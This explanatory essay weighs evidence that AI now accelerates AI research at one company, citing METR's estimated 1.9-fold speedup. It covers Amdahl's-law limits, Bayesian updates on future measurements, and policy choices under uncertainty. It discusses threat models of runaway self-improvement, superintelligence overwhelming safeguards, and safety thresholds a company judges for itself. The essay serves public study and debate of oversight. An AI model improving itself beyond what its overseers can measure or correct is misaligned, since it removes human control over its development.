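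A version that people could test is: "By November 2028, at least one company will be improving its models ten times as fast as Anthropic did between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of research done by AI." The figure of ten is arbitrary, and a proponent who means five should say so. The claim has four premises:

- AI already does much of the research at leading companies.
- AI's work is the main reason their models are improving faster.
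- Better models will speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.
- Shortages of chips, data or human attention won't stop the acceleration before it reaches tenfold.

#### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, rates AI's role in the company's own research on a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude had reached AL4 on 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work and reached AL5 on none of it.

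Anthropic based these figures on its own records, such as Slack messages, and had its own models do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate AI's work. OpenAI also reported on itself in September, when it said it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the work, and the system needed human help on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

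Neither announcement is evidence that models are improving faster. If the tasks Claude leads took no time and the other 74% of the work took as long as before, research would be at most 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. It could be faster than that if Claude also helps people with the other work, or slower if they spend their time correcting Claude's mistakes.

#### Whether AI is the reason for faster progress

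The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power had not caused this acceleration.

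According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain. If the figure means 80% of the increase in pace, AI added about 0.72 times the old pace, and without AI the company would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before.

Infobae also lists METR's reservations. The tests cover tasks that are easy to check, so real improvement may be smaller, and the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Because of these doubts, METR gave a wider range for the overall acceleration, from 1.3 to 3.

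Staff who answered informal polls thought the newest model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because they answered with little effort and faster individuals don't make the whole company faster to the same degree. Suppose that AI makes 55% of the necessary steps 12 times as fast and leaves the others alone. Research then takes

0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5

of the original time, so it is only twice as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a real example, in which people at Anthropic couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

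METR consistently distrusts staff surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on one to argue that the risk from automated research was low.

The figures depend on which models people count:

| Source | Who made the estimate | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | Anthropic | No sustained doubling of the pace |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic | 1.7 times the earlier pace |
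| November assessment | METR, using Anthropic's data | 1.9 times, including newer unreleased models |

These findings are closer than they look. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) says that the estimate in the Opus 5.5 card was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which fits both "no sustained doubling" and METR's range. He adds that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September before METR reported, the writer Ramez Naam noted that results on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks had stayed flat. His point still has some force because those tasks may resemble research more closely than the tests in Anthropic's index do, although he could not have seen the unreleased models.

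*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) argued that AI progress depended entirely on resources that people controlled, and showed no sign of accelerating through AI improving itself. One of its two graphs shows yearly gains on the MMLU test shrinking while spending rose. That is weak evidence, because gains on any test must shrink as scores approach 100%. If METR is right, AI's own work is now speeding up progress, which El Louadi would have to explain. He remains right that nobody has observed AI improving itself without people.

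Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Anthropic was about to go public, which might tempt it to make its progress look impressive, but METR thought the company's August risk report understated the acceleration.

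#### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

A doubling of pace doesn't show that another doubling will follow. Suppose that AI development goes through stages, that the first takes 12 months, and that the models from each stage make research 1.5 times as fast in the next. But the easy discoveries come first, so each stage also needs more work than the last:

| Work needed, compared with the previous stage | Length of the first four stages, in months |
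|---|---|
| 1.2 times as much | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.8 times as much | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 |

AI speeds up research equally in all three cases, but only the first leads to runaway progress. Whether improvements can outpace the growing difficulty is as much an economic question as a technical one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, covers the economic side. METR's estimate compares two periods, but we can't use it to determine which row we are in, because that depends on how the pace changes over several stages.

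So thezvi is right to use the word "naive" when he says that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, which supports the extrapolation. But METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic also removed the analysis behind the conclusion.

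#### Which result would move each side

Both sides expect Claude to lead more of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027, so a rise in its share from 26% to 60% would make headlines but do little to show which side is right. They disagree more about the pace itself. A sceptic would expect the pace to stay near its present level, or to fall as the easy gains run out, while a proponent would expect it to keep rising.

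Take someone who gives the restated claim a 20% chance. With some invented probabilities, an outside measurement in November 2027 would change their view like this:

| Pace, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.5 times | 20% | 75% | 6% |
| 2.5 to 4 times | 35% | 20% | 30% |
| Above 4 times | 45% | 5% | 69% |

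Evaluators with METR's kind of access would have to make the measurement and include unreleased models in it. The company would also have to agree beforehand to publish the pace and its margin of error, even if it kept the causes secret. Otherwise proponents and sceptics could still dispute whether the decisive evidence was hidden or didn't exist.

Meanwhile, people can judge each proposed measure separately. A yearly outside measurement takes some staff time and means giving up a little secrecy. It would be worthwhile even if the claim had only a 5% chance of being true, since it could also show that the sceptics are right. Immediately stopping all AI-led research would give up the discoveries it might make and achieve little if rivals carried on. Justifying a halt would require a much higher probability, a reason to expect disaster from faster progress, and a plan for the rivals.

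The record could then read: "In November 2026 I give this claim a 20% chance, because AI has probably doubled the pace at one company but nobody knows whether the pace will keep rising. In November 2027 I will look for an outside measurement. If the measured pace is more than four times the old pace, I will raise my estimate to about 70%. If it is less than two and a half times the old pace, I will lower my estimate to about 6%."

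### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments may have to decide before such a measurement exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people unprotected against a danger that has already arrived.

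Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a measure that costs 50 would halve the risk. The risk is either 1% or 25%, and both seem equally likely, so the average is 13%. Acting now saves 65 units on average and costs 50, a net gain of 15.

Now suppose that after a year the government will know which figure is right, and that a tenth of the danger falls within that year. If the risk turns out to be 1%, it does nothing. If the risk is 25%, it adopts the measure and gains

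0.25 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 62.5 units

The government has an even chance of being in that position, so waiting is worth about 31 units, twice as much as acting now. But if 60% of the danger comes in the first year, the measure will save only 50 units once the government adopts it, and waiting is worth nothing. In this example, waiting is better than acting now only if less than 36% of the danger comes in the first year.

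Waiting is also useful only if it brings information. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration expected to learn very little about extinction by 2030, which weakens the case for waiting until then to settle that question. The case is stronger for questions such as the pace of AI research, where a year of measurements could tell us much more. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that even there an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or rule out, and that the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

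#### Measures that help on either view

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust estimates of the probability of existential risk, recommend resilience. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations adapt slowly to new tools. A resilient society prepares to limit damage and recover from it. Their proposals include better defences against hacking, protection for whistleblowers, and requirements to report accidents. People would benefit from these even if AI progress stalled next year.

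Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose limiting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They argue that such limits are hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave everyone dependent on a few systems that could fail.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that people are already adopting AI much faster than this comparison suggests. It also doubts that the usual safeguards would hold against a superintelligence. Better defences might stop today's AI agents from breaking into a company, but nobody recovers from extinction. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree on the same point. Resilience is therefore useful on both views, but sufficient only if failures stay small enough to survive. A sceptic can't fairly offer it as a complete answer to someone who expects the first serious failure to be fatal to humanity.

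The two groups later published a list of points they agreed on, including that AI companies should be more open and submit to audits. Proponents and sceptics can support such measures while they still disagree, and the audits may produce the evidence needed to resolve their dispute.

#### Commitments that wait for a sign

People who disagree about whether a danger is coming may still agree on what to do if a particular sign of it appears. For example, a government could require companies to slow their AI-led research if evaluators measure it moving four times as fast as before. A sceptic who is sure this will never happen should expect the rule to impose almost no burden, and a proponent gets a response without having to persuade the sceptic first.

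A promise to slow down when a certain sign appears works only if the sign comes early enough. If the pace doubles every six months and a slowdown takes a year to organise, a rule triggered at four times the old pace won't slow anyone down until the pace is 16 times the old one. And if the company that makes the promise also decides whether the sign has appeared, it can always decide that it hasn't.

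Anthropic has such a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" also seemed to have been crossed. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood.

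This shows how a conditional commitment can turn into another argument about definitions. Without the policy and METR's access, outsiders could not have noticed that the sign might have appeared, but the company still had the final say. A stronger commitment would name an outside judge, the measurement, the action and its deadline.

### Declining to act on an argument you can't refute

Most people don't have time to do all this, and couldn't judge the technical evidence if they did. They may also be unable to answer a clever proponent's arguments. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander defends people who carry on as before in that situation.

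Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had nearly collided with the Earth within human memory. Alexander found the books convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then was persuaded again by Velikovsky's defenders. He concluded that in subjects he didn't know well, his finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was right. From then on he mostly trusted the experts. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness", after experiments in which animals that couldn't escape electric shocks eventually stopped trying.

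The likelihood ratio shows why this can be rational. Suppose an amateur gives a strange claim a 5% chance of being true. A skilled speaker would leave the amateur without an answer 90% of the time if the claim were true, and 75% of the time if it were false. Being left without an answer should then raise the amateur's confidence only to 6%. Now suppose a specialist also starts at 5%, but would be left without an answer 80% of the time if the claim were true, and would fail to find the flaw only 10% of the time if it were false. Being left without an answer should raise the specialist's confidence to 30%. An unanswered argument is therefore better evidence for people who are good at finding mistakes.

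The amateur only has to know their own limits. They don't have to think the speaker odd or dishonest, unlike Cegłowski's householder, who judges his visitors by their robes. Since the amateur has learned little from the argument, they should believe roughly what they believed before, rather than conclude that the claim is false.

The policy causes large losses when the argument is right. For example, someone might face 20 strange but persuasive arguments, each for an action that would use 50 units of resources. One is correct, and ignoring it would lose 1,000 units. An adviser uses 1 unit to assess each argument, recognises the correct one 80% of the time, and wrongly approves each of the others 10% of the time.

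| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Act on every argument | 20 × 50 = 1,000 |
| Ignore every argument | 1,000 |
| Pay for advice and follow it | 20 + 40 + 95 + 200 = 355 |

In the last row, the 20 is for the advice, the 40 is for acting on the correct argument, the 95 is for acting on false arguments the adviser approves, and the 200 is the average loss from missing the correct argument. Someone who can't judge arguments therefore does best to find someone who can before acting on them or dismissing them.

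This is harder with AI because the experts disagree, as the surveys showed. Alexander himself hasn't used the policy to dismiss the risk from AI, and he co-wrote *AI 2027*.

A private person can reasonably leave the question unresolved, but a government has less excuse to do so because it can hire specialists to look for a flaw in the argument, pay others to defend it, and require companies to give evaluators access.
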